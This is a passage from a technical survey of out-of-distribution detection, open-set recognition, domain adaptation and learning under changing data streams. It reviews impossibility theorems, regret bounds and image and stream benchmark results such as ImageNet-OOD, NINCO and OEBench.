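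The same paper also proves that when the data come from one of finitely many known distributions, OOD detection is learnable if and only if each of those distributions has a detector that is nearly optimal both on the known inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The overlap example does not meet this condition because no single detector is best on both kinds of input.

Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish *uniform* learnability, where a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but may need more examples for some distributions than for others. If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the known inputs, an algorithm can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. Suppose the known readings run from 0 to 1, OOD readings start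 at 1.3, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Training readings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are then enough to accept the whole known range and reject every OOD reading.

If the known range could have any length, no fixed number of readings would always cover it, so this problem is only non-uniformly learnable. It becomes uniformly learnable if the developer knows an upper limit on the range's length. Garov and Chaudhuri prove the same two results for distributions that don't overlap and whose density cannot change too abruptly.

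Their detector resembles a classifier with zero open space risk, since both accept only inputs near the training examples. They also assume that OOD inputs lie at a distance from those examples, and under that assumption the detector never accepts an OOD input. Bendale and Boult don't assume this, so they can only limit how much empty space the classifier accepts. A pest whose signals resemble those of blight would violate the assumption.

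Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties. This is plausible, but if so, a good benchmark result may not hold for data without those properties. The theorems don't require a system to learn the new class or to recognise a familiar one that looks different. Fang and colleagues' definition doesn't count a sketch of a dog as OOD for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, so their results don't cover it.

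Detectors that reduce each input to a single number have a further limit. They cannot distinguish every changed distribution from the original. For example, if the score is the distance from an average of 5, readings of 3 and 7 both score 2, so a sensor fault that turned every 3 into a 7 would not change the scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* builds on an earlier proof of this limit and shows that two different changes can also produce the same scores.

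### One new distribution with the same labels

In domain adaptation, the classes stay the same and the system has to keep naming them. The learner usually has labelled examples from a source distribution $Q$ and unlabelled examples from a target distribution $P$, such as summer plots with diagnoses and winter plots without them. A standard bound, which *From Approximation to Emergence* also presents, splits the target error of a classifier $h$ into three parts:

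$$\text{Err}_P(h) \leq \text{Err}_Q(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P, Q) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the classifier's error on the source. The second measures how much the distributions of the two sets of unlabelled inputs differ, as far as the classifiers under consideration can detect. The third, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one of these classifiers achieves, so it is small only if one classifier works well in both seasons.

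The bound is useful only if all three terms are small, and a developer without winter labels cannot measure $\lambda$. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the covariate shift assumption, that the same readings always have the same labels, cannot replace any of the terms. Without labelled target data, no algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and similar inputs alone, or from covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ alone.

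Their simplest example uses interleaved points. Suppose summer plots have odd humidity readings and are all healthy, while winter plots have even readings and are all diseased. Covariate shift holds, since no reading has two different labels. With 1,000 evenly spread readings in each season, the share of readings in any interval differs between seasons by at most one in a thousand. But a monitor that calls every plot healthy is right about every summer plot and wrong about every winter plot.

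Real diseases are unlikely to depend on whether humidity is odd or even, but the example shows that covariate shift needs a further assumption, such as that similar readings tend to have similar labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learned classifier can have an error above 50% with high probability even when covariate shift holds and the inputs are similarly distributed.

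Common remedies have the same weakness. One gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues show that this reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and greatly worsen it on another, even when the available data look the same for both. Another remedy trains features whose distribution is the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model has such features and a low source error but still fails on the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that making two sets of inputs look alike cannot supply labels for a region where the source has no information.

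Unlabelled target data can still help. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which is often easy to collect, and the labelled source sample can then be about as small as in ordinary learning.

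These results do not carry over to unknown classes. If a new disease affects 20% of winter plots, every classifier that uses only the old labels will mislabel all of those plots, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.2 and the bound on the error cannot fall below 20%. A system that could answer "unknown" might do better, but domain adaptation does not include that answer.

### A positive result on OOD generalization

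In OOD generalization, the learner may have no data from the distribution it will face. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for learners that have labelled data from several domains, such as summer and autumn, and then face others, such as winter. They assume that how much a feature varies across the training domains limits how much it can vary in other domains.

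Let $\phi$ be a feature, such as leaf colour. Its *variation* $\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E})$ is the largest difference, within any one class, between its distributions in two domains of the set $\mathcal{E}$. The assumption is that

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{all}) \leq s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{avail})\big)$$

for every feature that distinguishes the classes well enough. Here $\mathcal{E}_{avail}$ contains the training domains and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains all domains. The *expansion function* $s$ never decreases and approaches zero as the variation does, so a useful feature that is stable in training has to remain stable everywhere.

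For example, if $s(v) = 3v$ and the variation of leaf colour between summer and autumn is 0.02, its variation over all seasons is at most 0.06. For a classifier that takes weighted sums of its features, Ye and colleagues prove that the extra error in the worst unseen domain is at most a constant times $s(\mathcal{V})$, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the largest variation of any such weighted sum in the training domains. They also construct problems in which the extra error is at least another constant times $s(\mathcal{V})$, so nobody can improve the bound much without further assumptions.

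The assumption fails if a misleading feature is perfectly stable in training. Suppose every training image of a 0 has a red background and every training image of a 1 has a blue one, and the colours are reversed in the unseen domains. Colour then has zero variation in training but large variation overall, which no expansion function allows. The training data alone do not determine whether the task is to distinguish digits or colours.

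Ye and colleagues checked the assumption on about two million features from models trained on Office-Home, a collection of images in several styles. No expansion function fitted when they included features that hardly distinguished the classes, but one did when they required a minimum of 0.15 on their measure of how well a feature separates the classes. They needed data from the unseen domain to draw this function, so a developer with no recordings from winter, for example, could not draw it for winter conditions.

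The bound applies to a classifier that has finished training and compares its errors on the same set of classes. It therefore does not apply to a new disease or account for a monitor's improvement over the winter.

### Change that continues

For a stream, researchers measure the loss of a learner that keeps updating. In the usual set-up, called online convex optimization, the learner chooses a prediction or a set of weights $w_t$ in each round $t$, then sees a loss function $\ell_t$ and pays $\ell_t(w_t)$. *Regret* compares its total loss over $T$ rounds with that of a competitor. (Boult and colleagues use the same idea for a single action in their theory of novelty.) The two main versions are

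$$\text{static regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t) - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u),$$

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t).$$

Static regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice $u$ in hindsight, while dynamic regret compares it with a sequence $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ that may change in every round.

Suppose a learner must predict a number that is 0 for 50 rounds and 1 for the next 50, with squared error as the loss. A learner that always predicts 0.5 loses 0.25 in every round, or 25 in total. No fixed prediction does better, so its static regret is zero. A competitor that switches from 0 to 1 in round 51 loses nothing, so the learner's dynamic regret is 25. A learner that starts at 0 and then repeats the last number it saw is wrong only in round 51, so its dynamic regret is 1 and its static regret is $-24$.

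The learner with no static regret never adapted, which is why Zhou considers dynamic regret more suitable for open environments. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains that guarantees on dynamic regret are strictly stronger, because the sequences of choices it compares the learner against include all the fixed choices. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) shows that researchers can nevertheless rewrite a dynamic problem as an equivalent static one and prove bounds for it using results about static regret.

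No learner can keep up with arbitrary change, so the bounds depend on how far the competitor moves. Its *path length* is

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\|u_t - u_{t-1}\|.$$

For convex losses, the best possible bound on static regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) gives an algorithm whose dynamic regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T(1 + P_T)}$ for any competitor sequence. According to *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2019), an earlier bound grew like $\sqrt{T}(1 + P_T)$, and a matching lower bound shows that the 2018 rate is optimal.

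In the example, the number moves once, by 1, so $P_T = 1$ and $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ is about 14. If the stream were four times as long and the number still moved only once, this figure would double, and the bound on regret per round would halve. If the number instead alternated between 0 and 1 in every round, the path length over 100 rounds would be 99 and the figure would be 100, which is the total loss of a learner that is wrong by 1 in every round. The learner that repeats the last number would lose 99, and the one that always predicts 0.5 would lose 25.

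*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) distinguishes *universal* dynamic regret, which compares the learner with any sequence of competitors, from *worst-case* dynamic regret, which compares it with the best choice in each round. The difference matters when the data are noisy. If sensor readings jump around a stable average, the best choice in each round follows the noise, which a good learner shouldn't do. A universal bound also covers a competitor that stays at the average.

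These theorems assume that the learner finds out how well it did after each round. Even the bandit version requires this feedback, though the learner sees only the loss of the choices it tries. If nobody checks a forest monitor's diagnoses, the monitor has no losses to learn from.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee low error, because the competitor has to choose from the same options as the learner. If a new disease has no label yet, the competitor misdiagnoses every plot infected with it, so the monitor could do the same and still have zero dynamic regret.

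The bounds are also most informative over long periods. An agent such as Langley's underwater vehicle may have only a few dozen attempts before it fails, and with so few attempts, the constant that these formulas leave out can matter more than the rate.

### Zhou's two regions

Zhou also proposes a criterion meant to hold whatever changes. It divides the inputs into a region $\mathcal{X}_1$ of common cases and a region $\mathcal{X}_2$ of rare ones, possibly including cases that nobody has observed yet. Let $E_1(h)$ and $E_2(h)$ be the error rates of model $h$ in the two regions. The criterion is

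$$P\big(E_i(h) \leq \epsilon_i\big) \geq 1 - \delta_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, \qquad 0 < \epsilon_1 \leq \epsilon_2 \leq \epsilon.$$

The model should be very good on common cases and acceptable on rare ones, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error rate the user can tolerate.

Suppose a forester wants the monitor to be wrong about at most 2% of common plots and at most 10% of rare ones, and wants each limit to hold with at least 95% probability. Then $\epsilon_1 = 0.02$, $\epsilon_2 = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.05$. Both limits hold together with at least 90% probability.

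Zhou combines the two errors as $E = E_1 + \gamma E_2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to the rare cases, and states that $E$ is at most $(1 + \gamma)\epsilon$. If the forester sets $\gamma = 2$, this limit is 0.3, but using the separate limits on $E_1$ and $E_2$ gives a tighter one, $0.02 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.22$. $E$ is a weighted penalty, not an error rate, so it can exceed 1 if $\gamma$ is large.

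The limit on $E$ follows from the criterion by addition. Zhou hopes models will meet the criterion, but Li and Cherukuri read it as a guarantee. Their commentary also misprints its right-hand side as $1 - \epsilon_i$, which would make the required confidence depend on the permitted error, so a forester who accepted more errors on rare plots would automatically accept less certainty too.

No algorithm can meet the criterion under every possible change. Suppose half of the rare plots have blight and the other half have a new pest that produces exactly the same signals. The monitor has to give the same answer for both, so it errs on at least half of the rare plots, far above the 10% limit. Proving that an algorithm meets the criterion would therefore require an assumption that rules out such cases, as the theorems on OOD detection do.

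It is also hard to check whether a model meets the criterion. To be 95% confident that the error rate on rare plots is below 10%, a forester would need to test the model on 29 rare plots without finding a mistake. If one plot in a thousand is rare, finding that many takes about 29,000 plots, and the result applies to later rare plots only if they resemble the ones tested.

Zhou suggests modelling open environments with heavy-tailed distributions, in which very rare events can cause extremely large losses. The average loss in a sample can then be far from the true average, so the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest training loss may fail.

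## Controlled experiments on image benchmarks

Experiments can partly settle whether OOD detection and open-set recognition are different problems. If methods that do well at one also do well at the other, a developer can largely ignore the difference in name. Researchers have tested this mainly with labelled photographs. They train a classifier on some classes, then measure how well a detector separates images of those classes from images of others.

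### Where the unknown images come from

In a typical test of OOD detection, researchers train a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then show it images from other datasets, such as house numbers, close-ups of textures or photographs of places. In a typical open-set test, they train it on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and then show it images from the other four. In a common variant, they train it on four of the classes and then show it images from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of about 40 detectors, notes that both CIFAR datasets come from one larger collection, so their images look much alike.

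Unknown images from another dataset give a detector more differences to use. A house number differs from a photograph of a cat in its colours, edges and framing as well as its class, so a detector can flag it without detecting the difference in class. Wang, Vaze and Han found signs of this in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. House numbers already stood out in a network's early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Images of held-out classes activated those layers much as known images did, and differed only in later layers.

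Both fields usually report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw this curve, a researcher moves the detector's threshold through all its possible values and plots the share of unknown images it catches against the share of known images it wrongly rejects. If $s(x)$ is the detector's score and higher means more familiar, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{known}}) > s(x_{\text{unknown}})\big).$$

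Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The known image scores higher in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. In *Open Horizons*, a detector with an AUROC of 87.5% rejected 38% of the known images when its threshold was set to reject 95% of the unknown ones. The paper calls this 38% the FPR95, although the abbreviation usually refers to the share of unknown images accepted.

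### Each field's methods on the other's tests

Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from both fields on six OOD tests and four open-set tests. Some of the methods are just scoring rules that can be applied to a trained classifier. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The baseline, MSP, uses the highest probability. *Maximum logit*, from open-set research, uses the highest logit, and *energy*, from OOD research, combines all the logits as $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

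Suppose the logits for cat and dog are 10 and 8 for one image, and 3 and 1 for another. Both images get a probability of 88% for cat, because converting logits to probabilities keeps only the differences between them. The maximum logits are 10 and 3, and the energies are 10.1 and 3.1. The maximum-logit and energy rules keep information about the overall size of the logits, and unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller values inside a network.

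Other methods change how the network trains. *Outlier Exposure*, from OOD research, adds a set of images that belong to none of the known classes, and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the labelled data, $D_{\text{out}}$ the set of outliers, $\ell$ the usual classification loss, $u$ the equal probabilities, and $\alpha$ the weight of the second term. ARPL+CS, from open-set research, instead learns points that lie far from all the known classes.

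| Training and scoring rule | Average AUROC, OOD tests | Average AUROC, open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary training, maximum logit | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| ARPL+CS, maximum logit | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Outlier Exposure, maximum logit | 98.6% | 93.6% |

The order is almost the same in both columns, and Wang, Vaze and Han report a strong correlation between OOD and open-set results. Across the eleven scoring rules they tried with ordinary training, the rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The main exception is GODIN, which came first on the OOD tests with 97.2% but sixth on the open-set tests with 86.2%.

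Outlier Exposure also scored lower than ordinary training on one of the open-set tests, TinyImageNet (80.2% compared with 81.3%), so its higher average came entirely from the three CIFAR tests. Its 300,000 outliers came from the same collection of tiny images as the CIFAR datasets, although the experimenters had removed the CIFAR classes.

The training recipe could affect results more than the choice of detector. Maximum logit averaged 94.4% on the OOD tests, but only 85.1% with a shorter training recipe from another paper. Adding ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, raised the average to 89.4% with the shorter recipe but lowered it to 93.3% with the longer one. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether ReAct helps, even if they used the same test images.

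### New classes and new styles, tested separately

Most older OOD tests changed the class and the style of the images together, so Wang, Vaze and Han built a larger benchmark that separates the two. For semantic shift, networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are tested on other classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and networks trained on some kinds of bird, car or aircraft are tested on other kinds. Each test has an easy and a hard version. For covariate shift, the detector has to flag known classes in an altered form, such as blurred photographs in ImageNet-C and artistic renditions in ImageNet-R.

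Outlier Exposure no longer led in this comparison. The table gives AUROC using the maximum logit. The last column is the average of all eight scores for new classes, because the paper's averages for Outlier Exposure don't match the individual scores.

| Training | Known classes in altered form | New ImageNet classes, easy / hard | New birds, easy / hard | All new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 84.1% |
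| ARPL+CS | 73.4% | 79.9% / 74.6% | 83.5% / 75.5% | 82.1% |
| Outlier Exposure with images of places | 71.2% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M, a web collection | 73.1% | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% | 74.2% |

The size of the fall varied by benchmark. With images of places as outliers, the method was still slightly better than ordinary training at detecting new ImageNet classes, but nine points worse on the easier bird classes. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute this to the choice of outliers. They measured the average distance from each test image to its nearest neighbours among the outliers, and found that detection worsened as this distance grew.

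They also repeated the small tests with YFCC15M as the outlier set instead of the 300,000 tiny images. With these outliers, the method still improved OOD detection, averaging 97.6% against 94.4% for ordinary training, but it harmed open-set recognition, averaging 88.6% against 90.3%.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that Outlier Exposure helps less at a larger scale. On hard unknown images, it raised AUROC from the MSP baseline's 88.0% to 94.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but only from 83.3% to 84.8% with 200 ImageNet classes. On easier unknown images in the ImageNet test, it did slightly worse than the baseline. They did not test it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes because outliers that don't overlap with the test images are hard to find. The first version of OpenOOD used training outliers that shared classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification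 without anyone noticing.

The first set of experiments suggests that the names matter little, and this is largely right for scoring rules. Maximum logit and energy come from different fields, and both stay near the top on both kinds of test, including the larger ones. For methods that train on outliers, a more convincing conclusion is that the older tests could not distinguish between the problems, because the agreement between the fields depended on a convenient set of outliers.

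### Known objects among the "unknown" images

Many of the unknown images in the larger benchmark contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the usable images from the Places test set, 57% of those from Species and 25.6% of those from Textures. Only two sets had low rates, at 2.5% and 4.9%.

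Some of these errors come from the labels. For example, "hayfield" is labelled unknown in the Places set, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others come from objects in the background, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. One image of a flying fox, a new class, also contains oranges, a known class. A strong network identified the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. A weaker network wrongly labelled the scene a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

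Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no known object is visible anywhere in it. This rule avoids penalizing a network for naming the oranges, but it doesn't settle what the network should tell a user who wanted to know about the animal. Removing the contaminated images from Species reduced the share of "unknown" images accepted as known. The reduction was 26 percentage points for MSP and 33 for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of each known class. Contamination had therefore made both detectors look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

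Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked the two sets that supply the new ImageNet classes in Wang, Vaze and Han's benchmark, and found known objects in 53.4% of the easy set and 41.6% of the hard one. If a detector recognised every truly unknown image in the easy set but rated those with known objects like any other known image, it would correctly rank all comparisons involving the first group and half of those involving the second. Its AUROC would be $0.466 + 0.534/2$, or 73%. The network with ordinary training scored 80%, so part of its score must have come from rating images with known objects as less familiar than the benchmark's known images. The comparison of training methods may still hold, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

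Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. The best detector on NINCO still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often misclassify as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they misclassify as bagels. Some detectors that did well on such photographs failed on trivial images. ViM, for example, when used with one modern convolutional network, accepted every plain black, white or grey image, which a broken camera could easily produce.

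Researchers now often combine tests from the two fields. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tests an open-set method on NINCO and other OOD datasets, and on the easy and hard sets of new ImageNet classes. This makes methods easier to compare across the two fields, but it also means that newer work still uses the contaminated images.

### When a drawing of a known class should pass

Wang, Vaze and Han count it as correct when a detector flags the drawings in ImageNet-R. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, use the same drawings to test the detection of new classes, so the detector should accept a drawing of a known class and flag only images of new classes.

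ImageNet-OOD takes its unknown images from ImageNet-21K, so they look much like the known ones. It excludes classes that overlap with the known ones in meaning or that people can't reliably tell apart, such as "viola" and "violin", and contains 31,807 images from 637 classes. In tests of nine detectors on 13 networks, the best detector beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, an older test set from another source. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain was 0.9 points, and the detector that had led on OpenImage-O did slightly worse than MSP.

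The detectors' scores depended more on style than on class. When the known images were drawings from ImageNet-R and the unknown ones were photographs from ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 48% and ViM had 36%. This means that ViM scored the photograph of a new class as more familiar than the drawing of a known one in 64% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but the share of unknown images that ViM scored as less familiar than the photograph fell from 99% to 62%.

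The experiments also tested the detectors on networks with random weights, which have not learned from any data, so no input can be in-distribution for them. Some detectors still flagged blurred images as OOD. A detector can therefore react to blur without any knowledge of the training classes.

These findings have two limits. Yang and colleagues removed every class of living thing from the unknown images to avoid ambiguous labels, so their test doesn't cover new species. All 13 networks were convolutional. Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose NINCO dataset consists largely of species, found that several detectors clearly beat MSP with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that was first trained on ImageNet-21K. The advantage of newer detectors may therefore depend on the network or the kind of unknown class.

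Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test. They used the same unknown images as before but added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs to the known images, which the detector has to accept. For most detectors, AUROC on the hard unknown images fell by more than ten points. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, while MOS, which sorts the known classes into broader groups, fell from 72.9% to 66.2% and moved ahead of MSP. The order of these two methods therefore depends on how the test treats altered images of known classes.

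Some researchers propose a third rule, under which a detector should reject any image that the classifier would get wrong, including ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues found that MSP beat maximum logit by this rule on ImageNet-OOD (86.9% against 84.1%), although maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new classes. Maximum logit had gained that lead by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier got wrong, not by giving lower scores to new classes. Anyone who wants to prevent wrong answers would want those misclassified images to get lower scores.

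### What common detectors measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that such failures come from the approach itself. A detector like MSP measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose, while one based on Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution, and a classifier trained only on the known classes need not learn the features that distinguish other classes.

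A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance identified them as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network had not needed any features that separate cats from dogs, so it placed dogs close to cats in its feature space.

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled examples of both known and OOD images. No real detector has such examples. Even with DINOv2, a very large pretrained vision model, the oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses these features, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear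 one cannot. The experiment does show that known and unknown images are not always easy to tell apart by their features.

A related experiment restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that best separated known from OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of unknown image to expect.

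A network's uncertainty can also be high for images of known classes and low for images of unknown ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that detectors that use logits had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating just these photographs from ImageNet-OOD. Networks were often confident about images of striped textures, which belong to none of the known classes, and detection on these images was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP on average accepted 66.5% of the OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones.

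Li and colleagues consider several remedies inadequate:

- **A class for "anything else".** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then handled bottles and cans well but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
- **Outlier Exposure.** It improved the detection of most new classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than ten points. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, with the same type of network and the same outliers, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. A developer who checked only ordinary images could miss most of the damage.
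- **Bayesian methods.** These estimate how unsure the network is about its own weights. With more training data this uncertainty shrinks, and in their experiment detection became worse.
- **Generative models.** These estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. But an image can be improbable because it is a rare known case, and in one experiment a deliberately worse model of the known data detected OOD images better.

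One of their language examples supports the argument less well. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 96% of the sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. Li and colleagues count these as errors, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so only the source changed, not the classes. They themselves argue that many applications need a model to keep answering in such cases.

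The impossibility theorems suggest a partial reply to the main argument. Without assumptions about the unknown inputs, no detector can be reliable in general, so any practical method has to rely on an indirect sign. Li and colleagues would prefer to estimate the probability that an input is OOD, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. The numerator is the distribution of unknown inputs, which a developer usually doesn't know. Their criticism is still a useful warning that uncertainty and distance are substitutes that work on some data and fail on others.

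### Pretrained models and the older rankings

The older rankings of detectors hold only in part. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was best everywhere. On hard unknown images for CIFAR-10, a method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples scored 90.6%, compared with 75.3% for ASH, which removes most of a network's activations. On ImageNet, ASH scored higher, 78.2% to 71.1%. ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

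*Open Horizons*, from December 2025, includes a small open-set test with six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes. It compares three pretrained networks and trains only a linear classifier on top of each. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1% | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Energy | 64.6% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.1% | 49.1% | 87.7% |
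| Nearest neighbours | 52.6% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

The two distance-based detectors score close to chance with the first two networks and slightly better than energy with CLIP. The choice of network matters more than the choice of detector here, and it changes which detector is best. CLIP's lead doesn't show that older networks are unsuited to the task, since Wang, Vaze and Han reached 92.5% on the same kind of split with ResNet-18, a smaller network that they trained from scratch on the known classes. ResNet-50's low scores probably have much to do with using it unchanged on tiny images.

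Larger pretrained models help on harder tests. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, maximum logit wrongly accepted 80% of the ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller DINOv2 model beat a comparable network trained only on ImageNet in every test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, used without further training, was less consistent. It was much better on easy unknown images but not clearly better on hard ones, and on NINCO it performed worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

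Some of these gains may arise because the pretraining data already included the test classes. Li and colleagues saw AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jump for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the supposedly unknown classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar effect on NINCO but found no substantial difference between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that don't. The effect may therefore depend on the test set, and a pretrained model's high score is weak evidence of how well it would detect classes that are also missing from its pretraining data.

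## Tests in which the environment changes: data streams, tables and agents

Image benchmarks usually test a fixed detector on fixed sets of pictures. The detector cannot learn from its mistakes, and the benchmarks don't measure how well it would perform later. Other tests include changes in the environment. Some replay recorded data in the order they arrived, some alter a table between training and testing, and some change the rules of a game while an agent is playing it.

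### Changes in 55 recorded streams

*OEBench* examines how common Zhou's changes are in real-world data, except for changing objectives, which it leaves for later work. It collects 55 public streams on subjects such as air quality, electricity prices and flight delays. It sorts each stream by time and divides it into windows, such as 30 days of air measurements or two weeks of electricity prices.

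Nobody knows exactly when a real stream changed, so the team had to estimate it:

- **Drift.** Five detectors compare the data in neighbouring windows, and four others watch for a rise in the errors of a simple model.
- **Outliers.** Two programs score how unusual each reading is and flag those far above the average score for their window.
- **Changing features.** The team counted how many rows, columns and cells had missing values.

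By these measures, 80% of the streams showed drift in more than 10% of their windows, 90% had more than 2% outliers, and 40% had missing values in more than 5% of their rows.

The paper doesn't report how often these changes occur together, but it lists scores for each stream. Of the 55 streams, 43 have a drift score above 0.10 and an outlier score above 0.02, and 23 of those 43 also have missing values. Most of the streams therefore have more than one problem, though not necessarily at the same time. This supports Zhou's remark that the changes often come together in practice.

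The streams are less varied than one would expect from their number, because 35 of them come from four collections: 12 air monitoring stations in Beijing, 11 versions of an insect experiment, the weather in seven Indian cities and the air in five Chinese ones. The insect readings are real, but researchers caused the drift by changing the temperature.

The drift scores are also hard to interpret. The team tested their detectors on artificial streams of 100 windows. The average data drift score was 0.289 when three of the 99 steps between windows brought a change (3%), and 0.356 when 15 did (15%). The score rises with the number of changes but is far above their true share, so a threshold of 10% is not very informative. The outlier score was much closer to the true share of outliers, at 0.0088 when 0.8% of the readings were outliers and 0.0320 when 3.2% were.

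The study provides almost no evidence about new classes because it measures only outliers. In 35 of the 55 streams, the task is to predict a number, such as the level of air pollution, so no new class could appear.

### How ten methods coped

*OEBench* tested ten methods, nine of them on all the streams, and studied five representative streams in more detail. Each method first predicts every case in a window, then receives the correct answers and learns from them before the next window. The table shows half of the methods. The first three rows give error rates and the last two give squared errors, so lower is better throughout.

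| Stream | Plain neural network | EWC | iCaRL | Decision tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.136 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Electricity prices | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.286 | 0.272 | 0.256 |
| Insects | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.306 | 0.329 | 0.306 |
| Air quality | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.263 | 0.498 |
| Power consumption | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.818 | 1.278 | 0.800 |

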